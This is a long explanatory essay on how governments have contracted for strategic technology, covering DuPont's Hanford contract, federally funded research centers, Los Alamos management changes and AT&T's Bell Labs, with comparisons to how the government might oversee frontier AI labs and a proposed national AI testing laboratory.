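The Manhattan District (1946), the Army organization that ran the project, explained in the patent volume of its official history how it handled contractors' inventions. Some early research contracts let the contractor own its inventions and gave the government only a license. Officials renegotiated these contracts, with retroactive effect, so that a government contracting officer decided who owned each invention. Companies that brought their own expertise could still expect something in return, usually a right to use inventions outside the atomic field. By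 the end of 1946, the patent staff had recorded about 5,600 inventions and was administering 2,424 contracts and subcontracts.

| Type of work | Patent rights the contractor could count on |
|---|---|
| Supplying its standard products | Its own inventions |
| Production with some development | An exclusive license for uses outside the project's field |
| Production with research | A nonexclusive license for such uses |
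| Research | None |
| DuPont's work at Hanford | None, at the company's own insistence |

DuPont refused even to accept a duty to report inventions, and it would not do any patent attorney's work. When government lawyers drafted a patent application in the name of a DuPont employee, the company wanted a formal statement from the University of Chicago that nobody there had made the invention first. DuPont seems to have worried more about a dispute over credit than about losing a patent.

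Few contractors were as eager to give up their rights as DuPont was at Hanford, and DuPont accepted the standard clauses in its other contracts for the project. In three contracts, General Electric at first insisted on owning any invention that was not important to the project. The government's complete ownership at Hanford therefore resulted as much from DuPont's wish to stay out of the atomic business as from federal policy.

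### Who decided what

The contract and the memorandum divided authority among three parties. A major technical decision passed between them roughly as follows:

1. The Army set the goal, chose the site and supplied the uranium.
2. Chicago did the physics, proposed the essential parts of the process and answered DuPont's questions.
3. DuPont turned the proposals into designs for a working plant and selected the equipment.
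4. Chicago reviewed DuPont's major technical decisions and had to concur before the company acted on them.
5. The Army gave its approval.
6. DuPont built and ran the plant, and handed the plutonium to the Army on the site.

The plutonium went from there to Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory that the University of California ran under a separate contract. DuPont did not help design the bomb and expressed no opinion on whether plutonium would work in one.

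The Army used DuPont's calculations to decide how many piles to build. A pile running at 1,000 kilowatts for a day makes about one gram of plutonium, so a pile of 250,000 kilowatts makes about 250 grams. DuPont assumed that the piles would run at 75 percent of capacity and that the chemists would recover 80 percent of the plutonium. That left 150 grams a day from each pile, or 600 grams from the four piles in the first plan. The Army wanted plutonium in lots of 15 to 18 kilograms, which four piles would produce in 25 to 30 days and three piles in 33 to 40. DuPont drew up a schedule for one, two, three and four piles, but only the Army could judge whether the delay was acceptable, and its contracting officer chose three piles.

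DuPont could challenge the reviewers in Chicago. They had told DuPont's suppliers to store uranium in stacks of no more than five tons, in case a larger stack started a chain reaction. The suppliers struggled with the limit, so DuPont asked for a test. After Chicago ran one and found no danger, DuPont told the suppliers they could ignore the limit.

### From helium to water

The largest engineering choice was how to cool the piles. In November 1942 the Chicago scientists favored helium gas. DuPont's engineers agreed, ranking helium first and water last among four possible designs, according to the Atomic Archive. Water had the serious drawback of absorbing some of the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going.

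Then the physicist Enrico Fermi calculated that the chain reaction would be stronger than anyone had expected, so a pile could still work if water absorbed some of its neutrons. A Chicago group under Eugene Wigner submitted a report on a water-cooled plant on January 9, 1943. Greenewalt was meanwhile losing confidence in helium. He feared that the compressors would not be ready in time, that nobody could make the pile's shell vacuum-tight, and that the pile would be very hard to run. Smyth also noted that a leak would be dangerous because the high-pressure gas would carry radioactive impurities. The main problems with water were corrosion and a more complicated pile. According to the Department of Energy, Greenewalt reluctantly concluded in late February that Chicago's design was better.

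The Army wanted plutonium quickly and had no stake in which coolant was used, so it left the choice to people who understood the subject. Chicago proposed water, but the decision depended on what DuPont thought it could build and operate. DuPont could switch from helium at little cost because it owned no helium technology that it hoped to sell and the government was paying for the discarded design work. Smyth wrote in 1945 that the scientific information was still incomplete but that people generally agreed water had been the wise choice.

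### The spare tubes

The first pile, which Fermi's team started in Chicago on December 2, 1942, never ran above 0.2 kilowatts. Each pile at Hanford was to run at 250,000 kilowatts:

250,000 ÷ 0.2 = 1,250,000

An intermediate pile of 1,000 kilowatts at Clinton, Tennessee, was meant to split this jump into two steps, a 5,000-fold increase and then a 250-fold one. But DuPont had to design Hanford while it was still building Clinton, and the Clinton pile was air-cooled. The company therefore worked mainly from laboratory data. Smyth wrote that in peacetime no engineer or scientist "in his right mind" would attempt such a large increase in a single stage.

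Splitting uranium atoms produces other elements, and the memorandum warns that some of these might absorb enough neutrons to slow or stop the reaction in the pile, an effect called poisoning. Nobody knew which element might do this or how strong the effect would be.

In the same September 1943 memorandum, the parties described piles with about 1,500 tubes for holding uranium, which would be enough in theory. DuPont's final design had 2,004 tubes, according to the design volume of the Manhattan District (1946) history, and the company built that many. DuPont also provided nine control rods for each pile, although about three would be enough in theory.

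The first pile at Hanford started in September 1944. After several days of rising power, it faded and shut down on September 28, according to the Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations*. Running the pile produced xenon-135, a gas that strongly absorbs neutrons, and the buildup stopped the reaction. The xenon decayed within days, so the pile could start again, but it then produced more xenon.

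The remedy was to load more uranium, so that the pile made more neutrons than the xenon could absorb. The operations volume of the Manhattan District (1946) history gives the physicists' estimates. With 901 tubes loaded, the pile could run steadily at only about 3,000 kilowatts, a little over 1 percent of its design power. It would reach 94,000 kilowatts with roughly three-quarters of the tubes loaded and 216,000 with all 2,004. The physicists expected the power to climb further as the reaction burned off impurities, and the piles reached their rated power in early 1945. The additional control rods also turned out to be essential, because a pile was unusually reactive each time it restarted without xenon.

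Without the 504 spare tubes, Hanford would have produced less than half as much plutonium until someone rebuilt the piles, and rebuilding a radioactive pile might have been impossible. S. George Bankoff, who worked on the project, complained in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (2004) that well-known histories had largely skipped over the DuPont engineers who made the process viable. The spare tubes support his complaint, though Chicago also had to agree to DuPont's designs.

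The contract probably helped, because a company working for a fixed price would have paid for 504 apparently unnecessary tubes in each pile out of its own profit, whereas DuPont paid nothing for them. DuPont also had good reason to avoid a famous failure. But this arrangement can also waste money when the engineers' worries are unfounded. Hanford's designers also provided equipment to remove minerals and dissolved gases from the cooling water, and the operators later found that they did not need it.

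### Leaving, and coming back

DuPont had taken the job "for national war effort reasons only," and General Electric replaced it on September 1, 1946, a year after the war ended. The handover was possible because the government already owned everything a new operator would need except experience. General Electric had some relevant experience, having developed the welding process that the project adapted to seal the slugs.

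The way DuPont organized the work probably made it easier to withdraw. It had put the work in a unit called TNX within its Explosives Department, according to SNAC's *E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Company. Atomic Energy Division*. It also had no commercial plutonium business to close or defend.

General Electric took over a plant in uncertain condition. Radiation was making the graphite in the piles expand, which bent the tubes and threatened to jam the safety rods. The oldest pile had been idle since the spring so that all three would not wear out at the same time. The government could assign a different company to these problems without negotiating for the plant, though changing contractors did not in itself solve them.

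Four years later the government asked DuPont to return. In October 1950 the company agreed to build and run a new plant, later called Savannah River, to make plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The terms matched Hanford's. The Atomic Energy Commission would pay all costs, including the salaries of DuPont's staff, and the company would receive one dollar and hand over its patents and discoveries. Greenewalt, by then DuPont's president, told its 122,000 stockholders that it had accepted only after "assurances from highest governmental sources" that the project was vital.

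DuPont still feared the "merchant of death" label, and it now had a legal grievance too, because federal lawyers had filed three antitrust suits to break up the company. TIME reported that the *New York Times* columnist Arthur Krock called it an anomaly for the government to try to dismantle the companies it depended on in a crisis. The two policies were less contradictory than Krock suggested, since a government can need a company's engineers and still object to its power in commercial markets. But doing vital work at no profit did not protect DuPont from other parts of the government.

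DuPont could no longer plead inexperience, as it had in 1942, because Hanford had given it expertise that the Los Angeles Times (1988) described as "then-unique." The government renewed the Savannah River contract every five years and was still relying on the company in 1988. By then DuPont was preparing to leave, and the two sides were arguing about severance pay for 6,500 employees, which averaged $11,500 each and totaled about $75 million. DuPont insisted that severance was a cost of the work and that the government had promised to pay all costs. Even when a one-dollar fee settles the question of profit, the parties can still disagree about which expenses count as costs.

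### Hanford and the AI labs of 2025

No 2025 agreement with an AI lab reproduces DuPont's terms, though pieces of them turn up in different places.

| Question | DuPont at Hanford | Nearest match in 2025 practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The government, for all costs | Pentagon prototypes, for a fixed amount |
| Who owns plant and product? | The government | The Venado supercomputer, though OpenAI owns the model on it |
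| Who decides what is built? | The Army sets the goal; DuPont designs; Chicago must concur | Pentagon prototypes, with the labs' advice |
| Who decides how it is used? | The government | None; the labs set terms of use |
| Who bears losses? | The government | Nvidia's guarantee of OpenAI's rent, which is private |
| Who may inspect? | The Army and Chicago's scientists | NIST's separate agreements to test models |
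| Who can leave or be replaced? | DuPont left, and General Electric took over its plant | The Pentagon can switch labs but cannot take over a model |

The closest resemblance between the two periods is that the government turned to companies for skills it lacked and let them advise on the plan they would carry out. The one-dollar figure common to both is misleading, because DuPont received its dollar on top of all its costs, while OpenAI and Anthropic charged agencies a dollar instead of their costs.

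DuPont had no rival product. Its income came from chemicals, explosives and nylon, and what it learned about nuclear piles could do little to improve them. A frontier AI lab, by contrast, gives the Pentagon an adapted version of the model it sells to everyone else. Khlaaf's objection to letting labs forecast the risks of their own models would have been weaker against DuPont's engineers in 1942, because their employer stood to gain nothing if the project went ahead.

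DuPont also had no claim on the result. Its authority ended when it delivered the plutonium, so it could not have set conditions on how the bomb was used. Labs that own their models can set such conditions, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Whether contractors should have this power depends on how far one trusts the government with the product. DuPont's terms gave the Army undivided control, but they also meant that no contractor could block a bad decision.

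The Army was the only customer for Hanford's plutonium, so the work would have stopped if the Army had stopped paying. AI labs, however, could carry on without the Pentagon's money.

Chicago's role is the hardest to find today. The Chicago reviewers understood the physics better than DuPont did, and they did not work for the company. A company that builds a frontier AI system usually also employs the people who understand it best. NIST can test a finished model, but labs do not need its agreement before making major design decisions. Government ownership would also be hard to copy. The Army obtained it for a dollar because DuPont did not want to be in the atomic business, whereas a frontier lab's models are its business. To own them, a government would have to pay something close to their commercial value or compel the lab to give them up.

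## How do federally funded research centers work?

The University of Chicago scientists who checked DuPont's designs formed the core of Argonne National Laboratory in 1946, and the university's management company still runs it. *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the company won a five-year extension starting October 1. Argonne is one of the 41 federally funded research and development centers. These centers give the government continuing access to outside experts who understand a technology as well as its makers do but have no product of their own to sell.

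The centers spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, 98.4 percent of it federal money, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. Gallo calculated that their share of all federally funded research rose from 5 percent in 1953 to 17 percent in 2024.

### Access in exchange for limits

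An agency may sponsor a center only for a long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. The basic rule, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, gives the center access to government and supplier data "beyond that which is common to the normal contractual relationship," including sensitive and proprietary material. In return, the center must act objectively and independently in the public interest, stay free of conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor.

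Federally funded research centers are restricted from competing with companies because they have access to those companies' confidential data. Suppose two companies offer the Air Force rival rocket engines. An engineer at a center can read both companies' test data and tell the Air Force which engine is more likely to fail. Neither company would be willing to share that data if the center might bid against it next year.

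The two sides set out their duties in a sponsoring agreement. *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* requires it to cover the center's mission, its savings, any work for outsiders, and who gets the assets if the relationship ends. The agreement must also bar the center from competing with ordinary companies for federal contracts. It can run for up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it for up to five more at a time. At Energy Department laboratories, the operating contract also serves as the sponsoring agreement, according to the standard clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement* (2024).

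The ban on competing does not have to cover the center's parent organization. A for-profit company can run a center, as long as the center is a separate unit. For example, a subsidiary of Leidos, a large federal contractor, runs the government's cancer research laboratory at Frederick, Maryland.

Before each renewal, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center. *FAR Overhaul*, the 2025 model text that agencies adopt in place of the older wording, requires the sponsor to consider other suppliers, the center's objectivity and how well its managers control costs. The head of the agency makes the final decision. A sponsor that no longer needs a center must either find another agency to take it over or phase it out. The same text requires a sponsor to have enough in-house expertise to judge the center's work and forbids a center to manufacture in quantity without authorization from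 Congress.

These rules have changed little in substance. Koses's *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 35* (2025) told staff at the General Services Administration that the rewrite kept the policies and put them in plainer language. Formal revision is still under way. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) lists research contracting among the parts that the proposed rules of September 2026 cover.

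### Advisers, engineers and laboratories

The 41 centers do very different work, and the government sorts them into three categories. The spending figures come from Gallo and cover federally funded research in fiscal 2024.

| Type of center | Number | Example | Example's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study and analysis | 10 | RAND's Project Air Force | $48 million |
| Systems engineering and integration | 5 | Aerospace | $1.3 billion |
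| Research and development laboratory | 26 | Los Alamos | $3.9 billion |

Study centers such as RAND sell advice. RAND began in 1946 as a project inside Douglas Aircraft, which also sold planes to the Air Force. Rival manufacturers distrusted the arrangement, and Douglas worried that officials were denying it contracts to avoid appearing to favor it. RAND became an independent nonprofit in 1948.

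Systems engineers help an agency make a complicated purchase work as a whole. They compare designs, specify how the parts must fit together and test the result, but other companies build it. The nonprofit MITRE, which grew out of an air-defense project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958, runs four of the five centers of this type, and the Aerospace Corporation runs the fifth.

The laboratories do the research themselves. Sixteen of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), and most of those are also government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) sites. Federal employees run the seventeenth, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. GOCO describes who owns and runs a site, while FFRDC status defines the operator's special relationship with its sponsor, so a study center can be an FFRDC while working from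 its own offices.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Historical perspective* traces the government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory to the University of California's wartime work at Los Alamos. Congress chose to keep the arrangement after the war. The Senate committee that drafted the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 permitted management contracts to reconcile a government monopoly on bomb material with free enterprise, according to its report, which Ramey quotes. Ramey added that his commission saw its laboratory contracts as buying the management of a research facility more than the research itself. He thought almost none of a laboratory's work was suitable for a fixed price.

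### The adviser that could also build

While developing its first intercontinental missiles, the Air Force learned why an adviser's other business matters. In early 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann concluded that the Atlas missile needed stronger technical management than its contractor, the aircraft company Convair, could provide. The Air Force had too few engineers to do the job itself, so General Bernard Schriever, who ran the program, hired the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation for systems engineering and technical direction. Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge had founded the company the year before with backing from Thompson Products, which made car and aircraft parts.

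Ramo-Wooldridge wrote specifications, helped evaluate bidders and directed the manufacturers' technical work. It therefore saw designs and test results from much of the missile industry. A company in that position could write a specification to suit a part that it or its backer made, or use a competitor's idea in its next product.

The Air Force recognized the problem and barred Ramo-Wooldridge by contract from producing hardware for the missiles it supervised. The company later moved its missile work into a separate unit, Space Technology Laboratories. The company could still sell other equipment, however, and in 1958 the unit built the first Pioneer Moon probes. That year Ramo-Wooldridge merged with Thompson Products to form the company later known as TRW. Manufacturers that had opened their plants to a supervisor now had reason to see it as a competitor.

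In 1959 a House subcommittee under Representative Chet Holifield held hearings on the arrangement, and its parent committee recommended turning Space Technology Laboratories into a nonprofit. The Air Force instead set up the Aerospace Corporation in June 1960, which had no shareholders and sold no hardware. Space Technology Laboratories kept some of its work on existing missiles but lost its privileged position on new programs. It soon won contracts to build satellites.

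The missiles still worked, and the first Atlas went on alert in 1959, but the conflict damaged trust. An adviser depends on companies telling it about their failures, and they will tell it less if they suspect it will profit from what it learns, even if it never does. A hardware ban and a separate unit were reasonable safeguards, but they could not remove that suspicion while the same owners stood to gain on both sides.

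### What the Bell Report reserved for officials

The Aerospace Corporation had no profit motive, but it was still a private organization, and the Air Force relied on it for much of its technical judgment. In 1961 President Kennedy asked his budget director, David Bell, to review the government's use of research contractors. Bell submitted his report in April 1962, with the secretary of defense and the heads of NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission among his co-signers.

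The Bell Report accepted that the government would go on contracting out most of its research, but said that officials must still choose what work to do, set its goals, decide its cost and timing, and judge the results. It concluded that the management and control of federal research must remain "firmly in the hands of full-time Government officials" who answer to the president and Congress.

An official who cannot tell whether a design is sound has to accept the contractor's opinion, so the contractor makes the decision in practice, even if the official signs it. The report therefore called for the government to employ scientists and engineers good enough to challenge its contractors. It found that low federal pay and dull assignments were driving such people away, often to the contractors. It recommended higher salaries. It also recommended giving the government's own laboratories more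 important research, because people who stop doing research gradually lose the ability to judge it. Congress reformed federal pay later that year.

Ramey's division, in which the government decides what to do and the contractor decides how, follows the same principle. It is hard to apply when the contractor also defines the options. At Hanford, the Army chose the number of piles, but from a schedule that DuPont had calculated. The Army could still ask Chicago whether the physics behind DuPont's plans was right. An agency that gets both its options and its second opinion from the same organization has less control than its contract suggests.

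### Los Alamos changes hands

The University of California ran Los Alamos for 63 years, starting in 1943. The official who negotiated for the university did not know that the laboratory would design a bomb. The university's academic prestige helped with recruiting, and the university earned very little by the standards of a defense company. By the early 2000s, its maximum fee was about $8.7 million a year.

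A series of failures ended the university's sole control. In 2000 two hard drives went missing. In late 2002 the laboratory faced allegations that employees had used its purchasing accounts for personal goods, and it fired two investigators who were looking into them. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham announced the following spring that the department would open the contract to competition.

Worse problems followed in 2004, when classified disks appeared to be missing and a laser partly blinded a student. The laboratory shut down for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, according to Gallo. Investigators later concluded that the missing disks had never existed and that the laboratory's records were wrong. The department cut the university's fee for the year by $5.8 million. The shutdown cost more than 40 times the university's maximum annual fee, so withholding the fee could punish the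 university but could cover only a small fraction of the loss.

In December 2005 the department chose Los Alamos National Security, a for-profit partnership of the University of California, the engineering company Bechtel and two other firms, over a team led by Lockheed Martin and the University of Texas. The partnership took over on June 1, 2006.

| | University of California | Los Alamos National Security |
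|---|---|---|
| Years in charge | 1943–2006 | 2006–2018 |
| Maximum annual fee | About $8.7 million | About $79 million |

The larger fee was meant to attract experienced industrial managers and give the department more to withhold, but it did not prevent another serious accident. In February 2014 a drum of waste that Los Alamos had packed burst in an underground repository in southern New Mexico, and the repository closed for almost three years. The department cut the partnership's fee for that year by roughly 90 percent, to about $6 million. Gallo also describes a 2016 investigation into mishandled hazardous waste and an accident at an electrical substation that injured nine workers.

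In 2018 the department chose Triad National Security to replace the partnership, citing concerns that included health and safety. Triad's members are the research nonprofit Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California. Every operator of Los Alamos has therefore included the University of California, and reporters asked how much a new contract would change.

The government had real power here because it owned the site and could change the management without interrupting the laboratory's work for long. Most employees stayed through each handover, which protected scarce skills but also meant that much of the old organization continued under a new name. The fee increased ninefold without a clear improvement in safety.

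### Costs, growth and competition

Congress has made conflicting complaints about the centers for decades. In 1992 a Senate subcommittee blamed a "patchwork" of weak financial controls for the waste or misuse of millions of dollars. GAO has listed Energy Department contracting as at high risk of waste and mismanagement since the early 1990s, though it has narrowed the warning to the nuclear weapons and cleanup offices.

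Others think the department already supervises too much. Three think tanks from across the political spectrum, the Heritage Foundation, the Center for American Progress and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argued in 2013 that hundreds of federal site staff were second-guessing routine decisions. They wanted to give laboratories more freedom and punish those that misused it, in the worst cases by firing the operator, without adding rules for the rest. Their complaint and GAO's could both be right, because officials can check every purchase and still have little idea whether the research is good. GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon office in charge of the Defense Department's centers did not get yearly information on their performance.

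A second criticism is that centers drift beyond the special need that justified them. Long relationships encourage this because giving a new task to a familiar center is easier than holding a competition. The Energy Department requires an in-depth review when outside work at one of its science laboratories passes a set share of the budget. Congress has been stricter with the Pentagon, which it has barred every year since 1993 from establishing new centers. It also caps the staff time the Pentagon can buy from existing ones. Pentagon officials told GAO in 2018 that demand far exceeded the cap and that they had to defer work to later years. The cap forces them to set priorities, but it also limits useful work.

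Companies object most to the lack of competition. The Professional Services Council, which represents federal contractors, argues that private engineering firms are now as capable as the centers and that some are free of conflicts of interest. The Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders that advises the Pentagon, partly agreed in 2016. It found that companies could supply most of the technical services that once only a center could provide, but that there were often still good reasons to use a center, such as avoiding conflicts of interest or protecting competitors' confidential data. The companies' case is weaker for the laboratories, which the council acknowledged have specialized facilities that neither the government nor private contractors can match.

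A 2003 commission on the Energy Department's laboratories argued that competition for the right to run a center "imposes discipline" in ways that oversight alone does not. But the department estimated in 2009 that a competition took about 18 months of staff time and that each bidder spent $3 million to $5 million. The department concluded that new contractors had mostly performed no better than the old ones. It had an interest in avoiding competitions, but the record at Los Alamos partly supports its conclusion. Threatening to replace operators may do more good than replacing them, though only if they believe the threat.

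### A national laboratory for testing AI

The Bell Report's warning about expertise applies to AI because the people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that sell them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes an FFRDC under the Commerce Department as a remedy. The federation, a nonprofit policy group, wants the center to develop ways to measure AI models, help set international standards, look for security risks and advise on export controls.

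The laboratory would study models rather than compete to build them. Training a model on an industrial scale can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, the federation notes, whereas researchers can run experiments on existing models for a few million dollars a year in computing. It offers two versions:

- A prototype would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year.
- The full laboratory would resemble the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-sponsored center at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

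The main reason for choosing an FFRDC is that it can ignore the federal pay scale. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. But the full laboratory's budget of $130 million for 700 people is about $186,000 each, which also has to cover computers, rent and administration. It could not match industry pay unless it hired far fewer people. The federation relies instead on the appeal of public service and the freedom to publish, and points to researchers who have left industry for universities at much lower salaries. Those attractions may draw enough people for a good testing laboratory, though probably not the ones who most want to train the largest models.

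The proposal meets the other main requirements fairly well. Commerce already has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST that could judge the new laboratory's work, and the yearly ban on new Pentagon centers does not apply to Commerce. Speed is a bigger problem, because Commerce took 17 months to set up its existing cybersecurity center, from the first public notice in April 2013 to the contract in September 2014. Frontier labs can release several generations of models in that time, so the new laboratory would need a mission broad enough to remain relevant as the models change.

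A National AI Laboratory could give the Pentagon the independent risk forecasts that Heidy Khlaaf found missing from its agreements with AI companies. It could not fully replace Chicago's reviewers, who had to approve DuPont's major technical decisions before the company acted on them. FFRDC status gives a laboratory access to the government's files and the supplier data the government holds, but it does not oblige a company to hand over an unreleased model. The laboratory would need a contract with each AI company or a new law to get that access.

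### What a frontier lab would have to give up

The rules allow a company such as a frontier lab to run an FFRDC, but nearly every term would conflict with the way the labs make money.

| Question | FFRDC practice | What a frontier lab would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The sponsor, for nearly everything | Federal money in place of most commercial income |
| Who owns plant and product? | The government owns most national laboratory sites; the agreement settles who gets assets at the end | An advance decision on who would keep its data centers and models |
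| Who decides what is built? | The sponsor sets the mission | A federal agency's research priorities |
| Who decides how it is used? | The sponsor, for work it commissions | Less power to impose its own terms of use |
| Who bears losses? | Mostly the government; the operator risks its fee | A modest fee instead of the profits of ownership |
| Who may inspect? | The sponsor, with full disclosure | Officials with access to its plans and accounts |
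| Who can leave or be replaced? | The sponsor reviews the need at least every five years and can change operators | The possibility of losing the work to another operator |

Funding alone would be an obstacle to an AI lab becoming an FFRDC. When the government adopted the name in 1967, its criteria included getting at least 70 percent of funding from federal sources. To reach that share, a lab with $10 billion a year from ordinary customers would have to give up most of them or get more than $23 billion from the government, which is almost three-quarters of what all 41 centers now spend on research. The ban on competing for federal contracts would also rule out the dollar-a-year chatbot deals and the Pentagon prototypes. It is unclear whether the ban on quantity production would stop a center from serving a model to millions of people, because its drafters had factories in mind.

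A lab could avoid most of this by putting only a small research unit under FFRDC rules, so that the parent company could keep selling to the public and to other agencies. Such a unit might work well for a narrow task, such as adapting the parent's own model for a weapons laboratory. It would be a poor choice for testing models from several companies or advising the government on which to buy. If Google owned the unit, for example, OpenAI would have to show it an unreleased model and trust a corporate boundary much like the one that failed to reassure the missile makers in 1959.

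## How was Bell Labs controlled under AT&T's monopoly?

Bell Labs never had the independence that the rules for federal research centers require. Its parent, AT&T, designed, manufactured and bought telephone equipment, and sold service over it. The government controlled AT&T by approving its prices, limiting the businesses it could enter and eventually opening its patents to others. The government did not own the laboratory and, except in military work, did not choose what the scientists studied.

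### The telephone bargain

Under the usual utility bargain, a government shields a company from competition, and in return the company agrees to serve everyone in its territory at prices a regulator approves. Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* describes this exchange for today's electric companies. AT&T's version developed piecemeal over about twenty years.

By 1913 AT&T was buying rival telephone companies and controlled the telegraph company Western Union, and it faced an antitrust challenge. That December Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, sent the attorney general a letter of concessions. AT&T would sell its telegraph stock, stop acquiring competing telephone companies and connect independent ones to its long-distance lines. This Kingsbury Commitment restrained the monopoly, but Congress loosened it in 1921 by letting AT&T buy competitors with federal approval.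 Many lawmakers had come to think local telephone competition was wasteful.

The Communications Act of 1934 put interstate service under a new regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Carriers had to provide service on reasonable request, at just and reasonable rates and without unjust discrimination. States regulated local service. By 1964 AT&T's operating companies, which ran the local networks, answered to 47 state commissions and to city councils in Texas, according to a handbook that AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, produced for new managers (1964).

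Regulators generally set rates to cover a company's costs plus a fair return on the money invested in its network. Suppose an operating company has a network worth $1 billion and spends $300 million a year running it, including its payments for research. If regulators allow a 7 percent return, it can collect:

$300 million + (7% × $1 billion) = $370 million

If the company's research payments rise by $1 million and regulators accept the increase, rates go up to bring in $371 million. Customers pay for the research, and shareholders still earn their $70 million. This resembles a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract with the public as the buyer, except that the return grows with the network. A new $100 million telephone exchange would add $7 million a year to the permitted profit, which gives the company a reason to build more. In practice the resemblance was looser, because rates changed only after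 a review, and until then the company kept any savings or absorbed any overruns.

### How telephone bills paid for physics

AT&T and Western Electric each owned half of Bell Labs, which did their work at cost. Telephone users' money reached it by two routes.

The operating companies paid AT&T 1 percent of most of their revenue for a package of services that included research, engineering advice and legal help. Only part of this fee went to the laboratory. AT&T paid for research in fields such as physics, chemistry and mathematics, and for systems engineering, which meant working out how new discoveries could improve the telephone network.

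Western Electric paid for the design of particular products and recovered the money through its prices. When an operating company bought a Western Electric switch for its network, its customers paid for the switch over many years, along with a return on the investment.

The second route was harder to police because regulators controlled the operating companies' rates directly but Western Electric's prices only indirectly, by questioning what its customers had paid. A high price for a switch raised both Western Electric's profit and the investment on which the operating company could earn a return, so AT&T's shareholders gained twice.

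With this income Bell Labs could hire scientists whose work might take decades to become useful. In 1950 it had 6,000 employees, about a third of them professional scientists and engineers, and four of its staff later won Nobel Prizes in physics (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*). But in 1964 only about 12 percent of the technical staff did pure research, while 17 percent did systems engineering and 70 percent developed equipment. The telephone companies' needs determined the overall objectives. The transistor, a tiny electronic switch and amplifier, came out of semiconductor research in 1947, and then had to pass through component engineers, system designers and Western Electric's factories before it reached a telephone exchange.

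### Missiles, and a weapons laboratory for no fee

The government paid separately for its own projects, mostly through Western Electric. During the Second World War, Bell Labs worked on about a thousand military jobs, including radar, tank radios and machines for scrambling messages. Afterward it designed the Nike missiles, which began guarding American cities against bombers in the 1950s. AT&T's later work for the Army on defense against ballistic missiles led to Safeguard, which operated in North Dakota for only a few months in 1975 and 1976.

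In May 1949 President Truman asked AT&T to take over Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons, from the University of California. AT&T ran it from that November until 1993. The government reimbursed AT&T's costs but paid no fee, whereas DuPont had charged a one-dollar fee at Hanford. Because the government owned the site, it could transfer the laboratory to another contractor when AT&T left. It chose Martin Marietta, a defense company that soon became part of Lockheed Martin.

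Four months before Truman's request, the Justice Department sued to break up AT&T. The company's president, Leroy Wilson, pointed out that one part of the government was trying to dismantle the organization whose skills another part wanted. DuPont later faced the same contradiction at Savannah River, but AT&T benefited much more from it.

### An antitrust suit that left AT&T whole

The Justice Department sued AT&T on January 14, 1949. According to Watzinger and colleagues, AT&T owned or controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance facilities and 85 percent of local ones in the 1950s. Western Electric made more than 90 percent of telephone equipment, and AT&T's operating companies bought all of their equipment from it. The government charged that this arrangement and AT&T's refusal to license patents shut out other manufacturers. It wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and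 split Western Electric into three competing companies. It also wanted to require AT&T to buy equipment through competitive bidding and license its patents at reasonable royalties.

The Pentagon helped AT&T fight the case. In early 1952 it supported a successful request to freeze proceedings because of the Korean War. After President Eisenhower took office the next year, AT&T pressed for dismissal, arguing that national defense required an intact company. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to Attorney General Herbert Brownell that separating Western Electric from AT&T would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation."

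Brownell invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury." Stanley Barnes, the new head of the antitrust division, had inherited 144 active cases and wanted to settle as many as he could. According to History of Computer Communications, officials told AT&T in private meetings that they might drop the breakup but needed something in return to avoid looking soft on monopolies. In mid-1954 AT&T sent a list of concessions whose only major item was patent licensing. The Justice Department accepted the list's general outline in December 1955.

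Federal judge Thomas Meaney approved the resulting consent decree on January 24, 1956, after a brief hearing. According to *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (D.N.J. 1981), nobody had testified, and the court made no findings about whether AT&T had broken the law.

| Subject | Terms of the 1956 decree |
|---|---|
| Structure | AT&T kept Western Electric and Bell Labs |
| Permitted business | Mainly regulated communications, plus any work for the federal government |
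| Existing patents | Free licenses for almost any applicant |
| Later patents | Licenses at reasonable royalties |
| Technical information | Drawings and specifications for US licensees, at a reasonable charge |
| Inspection | Justice Department access to company records and staff |

Under the exception for government work, AT&T could build a missile system for the Army, but it could not sell computers to a bank. The commercial businesses it had to give up were small. One, Westrex, made sound equipment for films and had sales of $16 million in 1955, while the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting described AT&T as a $14 billion company.

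Barnes defended the settlement by arguing that confining AT&T to regulated telephone service would prevent excessive prices and stop it from excluding other suppliers. In 1959, after an investigation, a House antitrust subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit" because it let Western Electric remain the exclusive supplier. The subcommittee blamed both the Pentagon's lobbying and Brownell's lack of determination. Its record makes the Pentagon's influence hard to doubt, but cannot establish what a trial would have produced.

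### What happened when the patents became free

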